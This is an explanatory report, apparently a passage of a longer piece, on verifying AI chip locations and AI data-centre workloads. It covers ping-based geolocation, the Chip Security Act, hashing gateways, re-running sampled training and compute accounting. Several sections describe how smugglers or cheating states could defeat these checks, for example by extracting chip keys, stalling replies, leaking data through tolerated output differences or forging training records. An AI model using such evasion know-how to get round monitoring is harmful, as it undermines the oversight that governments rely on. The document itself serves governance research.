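Vibrations and sound can show that something exploded, but only radioactive material shows that the explosion was nuclear. North Korea's first test, in 2006, had a yield below one kiloton (1,000 tonnes of TNT). Seismic stations detected it at once, and about two weeks later a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon that matched a release from the test site.

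The designers wanted the network to detect a one-kiloton explosion anywhere on Earth. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs it, puts the threshold at about half that, 500 tonnes of TNT, or a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty bans explosions of any size, but the network may miss tests below this threshold.

A dispute in February 2026 concerned an event within that range. The United States accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site. China denied it. An American official then said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at the site that day, and that it was almost certainly an explosion. Floyd's organisation confirmed that the station had picked up two very small events 12 seconds apart. It said they were far below the level at which the network can identify a nuclear test, and that these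 data alone could not establish the cause.

Some rough arithmetic shows why the reading settles so little. A common formula for explosions in hard rock is

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons),

which gives about 5 tonnes of TNT for a magnitude of 2.75. But the American accusation was that China had muffled its tests by setting them off in a large underground cavity, which gives the blast room to expand before it pushes on the rock. In an American experiment in 1966, a cavity in salt weakened the seismic signal about seventyfold. If China had managed the same, the reading would fit a test of nearly 400 tonnes. It would also fit a small earthquake or some ordinary blasting. Seismologists normally separate explosions from earthquakes by comparing different types of wave, but with an event this faint, most of the waves disappear into the background noise.

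A visit might resolve such a case. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the treaty would authorise on-site inspections of events that the remote stations detect, but it is not on track to enter into force. Even if it did, 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to vote for an inspection.

### How many AI chips have gone missing

Unlike a missile silo, an AI chip fits in one hand and may change owners several times before anyone switches it on. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but the rule is hard to enforce, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). American companies design most of the chips but have them made abroad. A chip may then pass through several firms, such as server makers,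 distributors and resellers, before it reaches the user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it.

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace likely routes for chips into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had hidden tracking devices in shipments they thought were at high risk of diversion, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices can follow a shipment that investigators already suspect, but only until someone unpacks it.

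*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public estimate of the smuggling. It puts the combined computing power of the chips smuggled into China through the end of 2025 at that of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, which would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of it, smugglers would have supplied more than half.

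The range is wide because nobody knows what share of the smuggling is detected. Indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The total is about 375,000 if these cover 80 per cent of the diversion and about 3 million if they cover 10 per cent, before any discount for false allegations or for chips that never reached China. The researchers considered detection rates across this range, with 25 per cent in the middle, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. They also made a second estimate from the Chinese side of the trade, multiplying the number of black-market sellers by the volume each one handles. Its median was 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the estimate based on cases of diversion.

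The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but both ranges are so wide that overlap was to be expected. Other analysts' central estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. These estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its method for counting sellers.

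Almost nine-tenths of even the documented figure comes from two cases, neither yet proven in court. One is an American indictment that accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in servers. The other is a material balance, of the kind inspectors draw up for plutonium, for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites, which leaves 50,000 unaccounted for. Chips can be counted individually, so measurement error cannot explain the gap, but it could still have an innocent explanation, such as stock in a warehouse that nobody checked.

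Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating.

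### How a ping bounds a chip's distance

Satellite navigation, as used in phones, could locate a chip only if the chip reported its own position, and the chip's owner can feed it false signals. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, cites a demonstration in which such an attack cost about $200. Satellite signals are also weak inside data centres.

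Ping-based location verification relies on the speed of light instead. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware and returns it, and the server times the exchange. The signature proves which chip answered. Without it, a smuggler could leave a cheap computer next to the server to reply on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen.

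Let *d* be the distance between chip and server, *v* the speed of the signal and *t* the measured round-trip time. Let *w* be all the time lost on the way, whether to indirect cables, busy routers, the chip's own processing or deliberate stalling. Then

*t* = 2*d*/*v* + *w*, which gives *d* = *v*(*t* − *w*)/2.

The server has no way to know *w*, but *w* cannot be less than zero. Therefore

*d* ≤ *vt*/2.

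Light in a glass fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the query was sent, the chip is at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km away, because the signal travels there and back.

An owner who wants to mislead the server can increase the delay *w*, which makes the chip seem farther away than it is, but nobody can make *w* negative. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow reply does not show where the chip is, since a chip in the next room can wait half a second before answering. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" for this reason.

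No server in China can show that a chip is outside China, so the owner has to show that the chip is close to a server somewhere else. A chip in a data centre in southern Malaysia, for example, could answer a server in nearby Singapore. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a signal would need about 20 milliseconds to get there and back through fibre. A smuggler's radio link might approach the speed of light in a vacuum, 300,000 km a second, but the round trip would still take 13 milliseconds. If the chip answers in 5 milliseconds, it cannot be in Hainan or anywhere else in mainland China.

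The margin is much smaller near a border. IAPS gives the example of a chip that should be in Gdansk, Poland, but is in Kaliningrad, Russia, about 100 km away. To rule out Kaliningrad, a server in Gdansk would need a reply within one millisecond, and each further millisecond adds 100 km to the radius within which the chip could be.

Responses from chips that are in their declared locations are also delayed, because internet traffic rarely takes the direct route. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that could pass through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, travelling 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km. If the verifier assumes signals travel at the vacuum speed of light, to guard against the use of radio links, the circles of possible locations become 50% wider. IAPS tested this assumption with real timing data and found that chips might fail to prove a legitimate location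 in more than half of cases.

More servers, placed closer to the data centres, would make location estimates more accurate. In the tests described in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates*, the method located one chip to within 79 km where servers were dense, and another only to within 298 km where the nearest honest server was farther away. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to a signal round trip of about a third of a millisecond. This accuracy is usually enough to identify the country, but not the building.

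### What a smuggler can still do

The inequality holds only if the reply comes from the chip and the server reports the time correctly. Somebody who extracts the chip's secret key can put it in another device, which then answers from Singapore while the chip works in Shenzhen. Somebody who takes over a server can make it report any time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that the H100 appears to have protection against a related attack, in which the owner reinstalls old control software, but that the current version is probably not secure enough.

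A verifier can also lose the method's main strength by trying to pinpoint a chip's location. Many location systems use typical network speeds to convert a delay into a likely distance, then calculate the most probable location. A cheater can shift that estimate by delaying some replies and not others. IAPS cites 2010 experiments in which researchers shifted the apparent location by up to 1,000 km and escaped detection 74 per cent of the time. For export control, it is safer to ignore the estimate and use only the maximum distance each delay allows.

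The simplest way to evade a location check is to keep the chip from responding. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that pings reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. The server cannot distinguish a chip in a crate from one switched off for repairs or one in a Chinese data centre with no outside connection. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and 2 per cent of them are off at each weekly check. The verifier would find 2,000 unresponsive chips every week even if nobody had stolen any.

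Regulators could respond by requiring each chip to prove its location at least once a month. Chips are installed together in servers and racks, so missed checks would come in groups, and an inspector could visit the building with the largest group. But a smuggler would have up to a month before the first missed check, and by then the chips would probably be in China, where American officials can't recover them.

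A late alarm is still useful because, according to Feldgoise, enforcement aims to find and break up large smuggling rings, since stopping all smuggling is impossible. A company that keeps ordering chips would risk losing future orders if the chips delivered last quarter stopped responding to pings. Pings would be much less effective against a front company that buys once and then dissolves.

### Pings against inspectors

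In October 2026, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*, a study of which methods could establish where chips are. It examined five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation (satellite navigation, inference from nearby networks, and pings). To meet the study's criteria, a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

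Only physical inspections and pings passed. All the others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. With video, for example, an employee of the company under suspicion holds the camera, and Avellar warns that this person could stage the scene or generate the footage with AI.

The CSET team then compared the two remaining methods, physical inspections and pings, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and calculating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Pings found at least as many chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario.

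The ranking held in all 10 million runs of the model, but this shows only that it holds for any combination of values within the ranges that the researchers chose. The ranking is still plausible because the costs differ so much. Each visit requires somebody to travel to a data centre and check serial numbers, whereas a server network can ping one more chip for almost nothing. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

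The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which would have to send the inspectors, is also short of people and money. The government has asked Congress to give it $450 million for 2027, but Avellar expects even this would not close the gap.

Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings have serious limitations, and CSET favours combining them with a small number of physical inspections rather than relying on them alone. Pings can cheaply clear most chips of suspicion, and inspectors can find out what happened to the rest.

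### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes this wording from the March 2026 version of the bill.

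Under the bill, a mechanism can be software, hardware or a physical measure, and pings are not required. On-site audits at the approved destination would qualify. So would statements from the companies themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Commerce Department decides which mechanisms are good enough, so the law could result in a worldwide network of timing servers or just signed forms.

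Rehman's main complaint is that the bill describes the audits as "periodic". Audits on predictable dates would have the same weakness as fixed visits to a nuclear plant. The word does not rule out random dates, so the department could require them, but it would have to do so on its own initiative.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the chip security bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In June the Michigan congressman Bill Huizenga (2026) offered an amendment to the House's defence bill that would begin with a government assessment of possible mechanisms. By July the chip security bill was also on course to be included in the Senate's version, according to *Tech*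 (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

Negotiators released the joint text of the defence bill, which includes the Chip Security Act, late on 8 December 2026. As of 9 December the act was not yet law. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the text was due before the House Rules Committee that day and still needed final votes in both chambers. It cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was expected to adopt new export controls within days.

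### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia "never put anything in writing" but had privately responded to the technical measures with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

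Foster wants the bill to pass, and there is no record of the conversations, but his account fits what Nvidia has done since. At the end of November the company said it would require some foreign cloud firms to verify the location of their chips, though it gave no starting date. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, covers about 100,000 chips. A few days after the announcement, Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed the software to help detect and prevent smuggling, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

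This makes "potentially infeasible" hard to defend as a description of the basic technique. The objection that it is untested is stronger. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that working prototypes exist on H100 chips. It complains that the industry opposes deployment until the system has been validated at global scale, which can't be done without deploying it. That is a fair point about scale, but a prototype on a cooperative owner's chips shows only that the timing works. It doesn't test whether the system can withstand a smuggler who has many chips and a strong incentive to extract the keys.

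Researchers who favour the idea disagree about how long it would take. Avellar's report covers only methods that could be working within about a year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes two steps, a software update from the chip maker to automate the checks and a network of trusted servers near the main data-centre hubs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* also rates pings as highly feasible, but allows two to four years. Smugglers have no reason to install the software update, so it won't reach chips they already have.

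### Where a chip is and who uses it

Another criticism is that even perfect tracking would not show who uses or controls a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a server in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or could belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

The article also argues that tracking cannot work at scale because chips sit inside servers, in buildings with several layers of owners and tenants. This argument is less convincing, since a ping goes to the chip itself regardless of who owns the building. But the article is right about users. Better timing will not show what the chips are computing or for whom, so finding that out takes other methods.

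How much this matters depends on the rule's purpose. Location checks suit a rule meant to keep the hardware out of China, where no American official can inspect it or cut off its users. They are a poor way to enforce a limit on how much computing power Chinese developers can use, because those developers can rent chips in other countries. American export rules generally permit such rentals, so Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves them out. A Chinese firm could therefore train a model on thousands of rented chips in Malaysia that would all pass their location checks.

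## Checking what AI data centres are used for

In 2026 many people who build AI asked for ways to check what AI chips are computing. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of companies that develop the most advanced models, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an open letter (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Their main concern is AI systems that take over much of the work of designing their own successors.

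In November, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed that, as a first step, companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Eli Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that almost any limit on AI development fails if a company can do the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants verification for a stricter purpose, an international agreement to halt or limit AI development.

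### Four things to establish

The most detailed plan for such checks comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. It covers only large-scale computing, which means thousands of advanced chips working for several months. Suppose a treaty forbids companies to release a large model until it passes a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons. A company declares the model, the data and code that produced it, and the test result. The inspectors then have to establish four things:

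- the company produced the model in the way it declared;
- the declared model meets the rule, here by passing the test;
- the company's known data centres did no large job that is missing from the declaration;
- the company has no undeclared data centre, or scattered collection of chips, big enough for a large job.

A cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false training records but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, a cheat will build a hidden data centre, so the regime's effective detection rate is 20 per cent.

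The second check is only as reliable as the test it uses. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research notes that AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to measure them, and better monitoring of data centres won't fix that. Inspectors would also have to run the test without copying the model, which requires special hardware or cryptography.

Baker and colleagues look to six sources of evidence, which they call layers: security features inside the chips, taps on the network, power meters and other physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer, if fully built, could cover all four checks by itself, so the idea is that a cheater would have to defeat all six.

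### Certificates from the chip

The best place to record what a chip computes is on the chip itself. Many chips already have "secure boot", a feature that lets them start only with approved control software. In the on-chip scheme, a company that loads a job also states where in memory the training data and the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) are. The control software checks these statements against what the chip does, then signs a certificate that records which code and data produced which model. Inspectors compare the certificates with the company's declaration. The chip also counts the certificates it has issued, so that the company can't delete one unnoticed.

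Some designs go beyond monitoring and have the chip block any job that breaks the rule, which would make even a hidden data centre useless for cheating. The chip then also acts as an off-switch, and several governments might have to approve its use.

Checks that rely on the chip are hard to secure because the party under inspection owns it and can take it apart in private. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable security features in 2024. Engineers can't repair some flaws after manufacture because the faulty part is in the silicon. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

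Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that track how many operations it performs. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Nvidia designed them for debugging and that the control software can access them. They would suit a regulator dealing with a cooperative cloud company much better than a treaty between rivals.

### Taps on the network

A network tap copies the data that passes along a cable. Inspectors could put taps between the servers in a cluster, or even between individual chips, and record a random sample of the data and instructions the chips exchange. They would compare the sample with the traffic the declared job should have produced. A mismatch would suggest a false declaration or an extra job.

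A link between servers can carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds. Links between chips are about ten times faster, and some are inside the same package as the chip, so tapping those would mean redesigning the hardware. Even with a good sample of the traffic, nobody has a reliable way to prove that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

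Taps also raise the problem that neither side trusts the monitoring equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a design meant to remove the need for a processor that both sides trust. It puts a gateway on every cable between the data centre and the outside world and doesn't monitor traffic between chips, because a secret training run is of little use if the finished model can't leave the building.

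The gateway relies on hashes, short fingerprints that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can practically construct different data with the same one. Each message goes through these steps:

1. The gateway overwrites parts of the message's address information that the sender could otherwise choose freely, because those choices could spell out a secret message. The new values come from a digital coin flip. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.
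2. It holds messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them can't carry a code.
3. It calculates a hash of the content and sends only the hash to the inspector. The company stores the content.
4. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random. The company has to supply the matching content to a secure facility, where computers re-run the work that supposedly produced it.

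Optical splitters, simple parts that divide a beam of light in two, give each side a copy of what passes through the gateway. This lets the company confirm that the inspector receives only hashes, and the inspector confirm that the company hasn't altered them.

If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

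1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records at random gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed does not grow with the total traffic, so the method suits very large data centres.

What could still get out? When a computer re-runs an AI model, the text may not come out exactly the same, and a cheat can hide data in the differences that inspectors have to tolerate. Cankaya and colleagues put this at about 0.1 bits per token, a token being a word or part of one. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that is

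200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second.

In the worst case, where every chip is busy serving users and the cheat controls all the output, the cheat could smuggle out a secretly trained model of one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, in a little over two days. To limit this leak, the gateway needs AI systems whose output inspectors can reproduce exactly, or very nearly. Faked hardware failures, another possible route, would carry only about a thousand bits a day.

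Even a leak-proof gateway would not stop a secret job whose useful result is short. A hidden model could run for a month on a weapon design or a military plan and send out one page. The design also assumes that somebody guards the building against radio transmitters and other hidden connections.

Nobody has built the gateway yet. A software simulation of the message-cleaning step handled about 39 million bits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a typical data-centre link. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans traffic at full speed. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, which suggests that the lack of one is due more to funding than to technical difficulty.

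### Re-running a sample of the work

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, and developers save copies of the weights along the way. To check a declared training run, an inspector picks two consecutive copies at random, starts from the earlier one, and runs the declared code on the declared data. If the result matches the later copy, that part of the run passes. For a model already in use, the inspector can re-run a sample of users' queries instead.

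Even when results are reported honestly, repeating the computation may not reproduce them exactly, because chips round numbers as they go. For example, a calculator that keeps three digits rounds 100.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 to 100 twice still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips add huge quantities of numbers in an order that can change from one run to the next, and different models of chip use different orders.

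One remedy is to make the computation repeatable. Baker and colleagues found six sources of variation in inference (the use of a finished model) and a fairly simple fix for each. The fixes include recording the random numbers, re-running queries in the same batches and using whole-number arithmetic. Training is harder to repeat exactly without slowing it down.

Checkers can instead measure how much results vary between honest training runs and accept differences up to that size. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this in *OVIG* for cases where a customer pays a company to adapt an existing model. They compared gradients, the values calculated during training to decide how to change each of the model's weights. They set the tolerance by running the same training on different chips. They tested the method on ten GPUs, the type of chip most used for AI, with models for language, images and image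 generation. The training company had to commit to its records before it learned which parts would be checked.

With fixed settings, the test wrongly rejected honest work less than 0.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers reused a tolerance with different data or hardware, the rate of wrongful rejection averaged 0.055 per cent and reached 1.1 per cent in the worst case. The test caught every shortcut they tried, including skipped data and less precise arithmetic. They tried an attack designed to stay within a known tolerance, but it failed to change the model's behaviour as intended. Saving evidence only every 2,000 steps cut storage by a factor of almost 2,000, and the whole procedure added 14.3 per cent to the cost of computing.

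These are the best figures so far for checking training across different chips, but they come from a much easier setting than a treaty. The training company stands to lose a deposit if caught, and a majority of the checkers must be honest. The system also doesn't keep the data private in a dispute. False alarms would also add up over many checks. If an honest stretch of training fails 0.5 per cent of the time, and failures are independent, an inspector who checks 100 stretches has a 39 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. After a single failed check, treaty inspectors would have to look again before anyone made an accusation.

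A more basic problem is that a record can be reproducible and still false. A company could submit "training" code that copies finished weights out of a data file, and an inspector who ran it would get exactly the declared result. The company could also join the records of two different training runs. If the join affects one of the record's 2,000 stretches, an inspector who checks 50 at random has a 2.5 per cent chance of finding it.

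Inspectors can make such forgeries harder. They can quickly check every stretch of training for sudden jumps in the weights, which should reveal a join. They can also require the company to train on its data in a random order it didn't choose, and test whether the model remembers the data it supposedly saw last. But in some kinds of training the model generates its own data as it learns, so nobody can shuffle the data beforehand. Few experiments have tested these defences, and Baker and colleagues accept that someone may invent a forgery that gets past all of them.

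### Making the chip-hours add up

Re-running a declared job shows that it took place, but not that the cluster did nothing else. To check for undeclared work, inspectors can estimate how much computing the cluster did and subtract what the declared jobs needed. This method is called compute accounting, and it resembles the material balance at a nuclear plant.

Take a cluster of 10,000 chips. Electricity meters show that all of them were busy for 30 days, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. Real jobs never reach that peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The time a declared job should have taken is therefore

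chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × share of peak achieved).

The company declares that it trained a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so this model would have taken about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The company also declares that it used 10²⁴ operations to answer users.

| | Operations | Assumed share of peak | Chip-hours |
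|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 6 × 10²⁴ | 40% | 4.17 million |
| Answering users | 1 × 10²⁴ | 20% | 1.39 million |
| Total explained | | | 5.56 million |
| Total on the meters | | | 7.20 million |
| Unexplained | | | 1.64 million |

The unexplained time equals about 2,300 chips working all month, enough to repeat 40 per cent of the declared training run. The company could have used it for a secret job. But if its engineers wrote slow code and training reached only 30 per cent of peak, the run took 5.56 million chip-hours instead of 4.17 million, leaving 0.26 million unexplained.

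Inspectors therefore have to decide what efficiency to assume. If they assume 30 per cent and the company secretly achieves 40, it can hide 1.39 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues would assume that companies are close to the best achievable efficiency, which limits how much cheats can hide but makes honest, inefficient companies look guilty. They suggest helping those companies improve their code, though a government might be reluctant to give that help to a rival.

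The error also matters more as clusters grow. In this example, an uncertainty of 10 per cent is 1,000 chips, too few for a job that counts as large-scale. In a cluster of 200,000 chips, the same percentage is 20,000. Large reprocessing plants have the same problem with plutonium.

Better sensors can reduce the uncertainty. Inspectors could measure the power each chip draws and multiply it by the operations the chip performs per unit of energy, but that ratio varies with the type of job and even the weather. While training Llama 3, Meta noticed that the cluster's speed changed by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. Chips also sometimes repeat a calculation because that is quicker than fetching the stored answer, so they perform more operations than the model needs.

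Inspectors could also compare a job's pattern of power use over time with that of the same job on a reference machine. Ansari reports that software using data on power, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, in tests where operators cooperated. A treaty would need the software to work against operators who disguise their jobs, but nobody has systematically tested how well it does so.

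A company can also inflate its declarations to account for suspicious chip-hours, for example by claiming that it ran the same experiment twice. Compute accounting therefore depends on the re-runs to confirm the declared jobs, but it is still needed because the re-runs cannot find undeclared ones.

### What employees know

Large AI projects involve many people. The published contributor lists have 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini, and they leave out most of the people who build and maintain the data centres. Anyone involved might notice that a declaration is false.

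A company that wants to stop whistleblowers can watch its employees' computers and offices, so encrypted email is not enough. Baker and colleagues propose that the company regularly send relevant employees to an office that the inspectors control. All visits are equally long, so that a longer one doesn't give a whistleblower away. There, employees can read the parts of the company's declaration that concern their own work and tell the inspectors whether they are true. The inspectors don't see the declaration, which protects the company's secrets. Rewards could also help. The US financial regulator awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023.

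Inspectors can use the same access to interview many employees about one project and compare their answers, hoping that people who are lying will contradict each other. Governments can also gather evidence without the company's consent, through spies and intercepted messages, but they may not want to share it.

How well human sources work depends mostly on how many people know about a violation. If each person has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent when 100 people know and 18 per cent when ten do. A government can lower these odds further by picking a few loyal engineers and watching them closely, and AI may also lower them by replacing engineers. Human sources are still valuable because they need almost no new technology and because defeating the technical checks would require people who could report it, such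 as hardware specialists and technicians with access to the servers.

### Data centres that nobody declared

A company could evade the sensors in its declared data centres by using an undeclared one. Satellites can find large buildings, power lines and waste heat, but they have trouble finding a data centre underground or inside an ordinary factory. MIRI therefore recommends tracking the chips rather than the buildings. Inspectors would record each advanced chip when it leaves the chip factory, then check random samples of the recorded chips, in person or by location pings, until the chips are destroyed.

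This would work well for new chips, since so few factories make them. Existing chips would be harder to account for, because no complete record of them exists. If Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling into China is right, the smuggled chips alone would fill more than a hundred clusters of 5,000 chips each. Somebody would have to find most of them before a treaty could start with a reliable count.

### What is ready

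In an April 2026 review, Ansari rated 20 hardware-related methods of monitoring, verifying and enforcing AI rules on a scale from deployable to speculative. Most of the deployable methods either collect general information, such as billing records and electricity use, or are administrative, such as export controls. The main exception is physical inspection. The methods that a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips and proof of how a company trained a model, still require research. The ratings reflect one researcher's reading of published work rather than tests, but they broadly agree with Baker and colleagues' findings.

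| Method | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Visits to count chips and check servers | Available now |
| Electricity meters and cloud billing records | In use, for commercial purposes |
| Recognising training from power and traffic | Works with cooperative operators |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Established in other fields, ready to adapt |
| Re-running samples of inference | Pilot under construction |
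| Re-running samples of training | Experiments on adapting existing models |
| Gateway that hashes outside traffic | Design with a partial software simulation |
| Compute accounting precise enough for a treaty | Proposal |
| Taps on the links between individual chips | Proposal |
| Secure certificates from the chips | Limited versions exist, not safe against a state |

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering company Amodo, describes two projects that are making progress on items in the middle rows of the table. Amodo is building a pilot system that taps the network of one rack of Nvidia H200 chips and re-runs samples of the work. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment for a government-funded team to attack. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.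 The field most lacks this kind of independent testing, because almost all the published figures come from people testing their own designs.

Verification devices built into chips will take the longest to put in place. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip meters, and that it would take four more years for enough of the world's chips to have them. If the companies started now, enough chips would have meters between 2032 and 2034. By then, chip-making may have spread to countries that don't want the meters.

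*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that pausing AI training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. The author disclaims any expertise, but the conclusion follows from what inspectors can currently verify. They can confirm that a data centre is switched off, but not yet that a working one is only answering customers' questions. Better verification would therefore mainly allow a treaty to leave more of the industry running.

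### Smaller and more scattered training

All of these methods assume that dangerous AI needs a lot of computing power concentrated in a few places. Developers have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, which makes them hard to recognise as parts of one job. A customer could also divide the work among cloud companies. BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train. That work could be split into 58 jobs of 10²² operations, each of which would go unreported if the reporting threshold were just above that size.

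It is unclear whether AI training spread across many sites can keep up with training in the largest data centres. Even if it can, tracking chips and relying on whistleblowers would still work, since neither depends on finding one big building.

Better algorithms are a more lasting problem, because they reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability. If the requirement halved every year, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 300 in five years, far below the thousands of chips that inspectors would be watching. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't hold back a particular ability forever. But verification could keep track of the most advanced models and give governments time to prepare defences before everyone else can build similar ones.

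Training compute may also be a poor measure of a model's risk. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer could train a model above this threshold, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller one that stays below. Adapting an existing model for a new purpose usually takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train it originally.

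Models can also gain ability after training, by reasoning for longer or making many attempts at a problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ training operations but might need only 10²⁴ in a model that does more computation on each question. The paper also reviews 20 ways to govern models in use. Fifteen of them use technology that companies already run commercially, but none is adequate against a state that operates the model itself.

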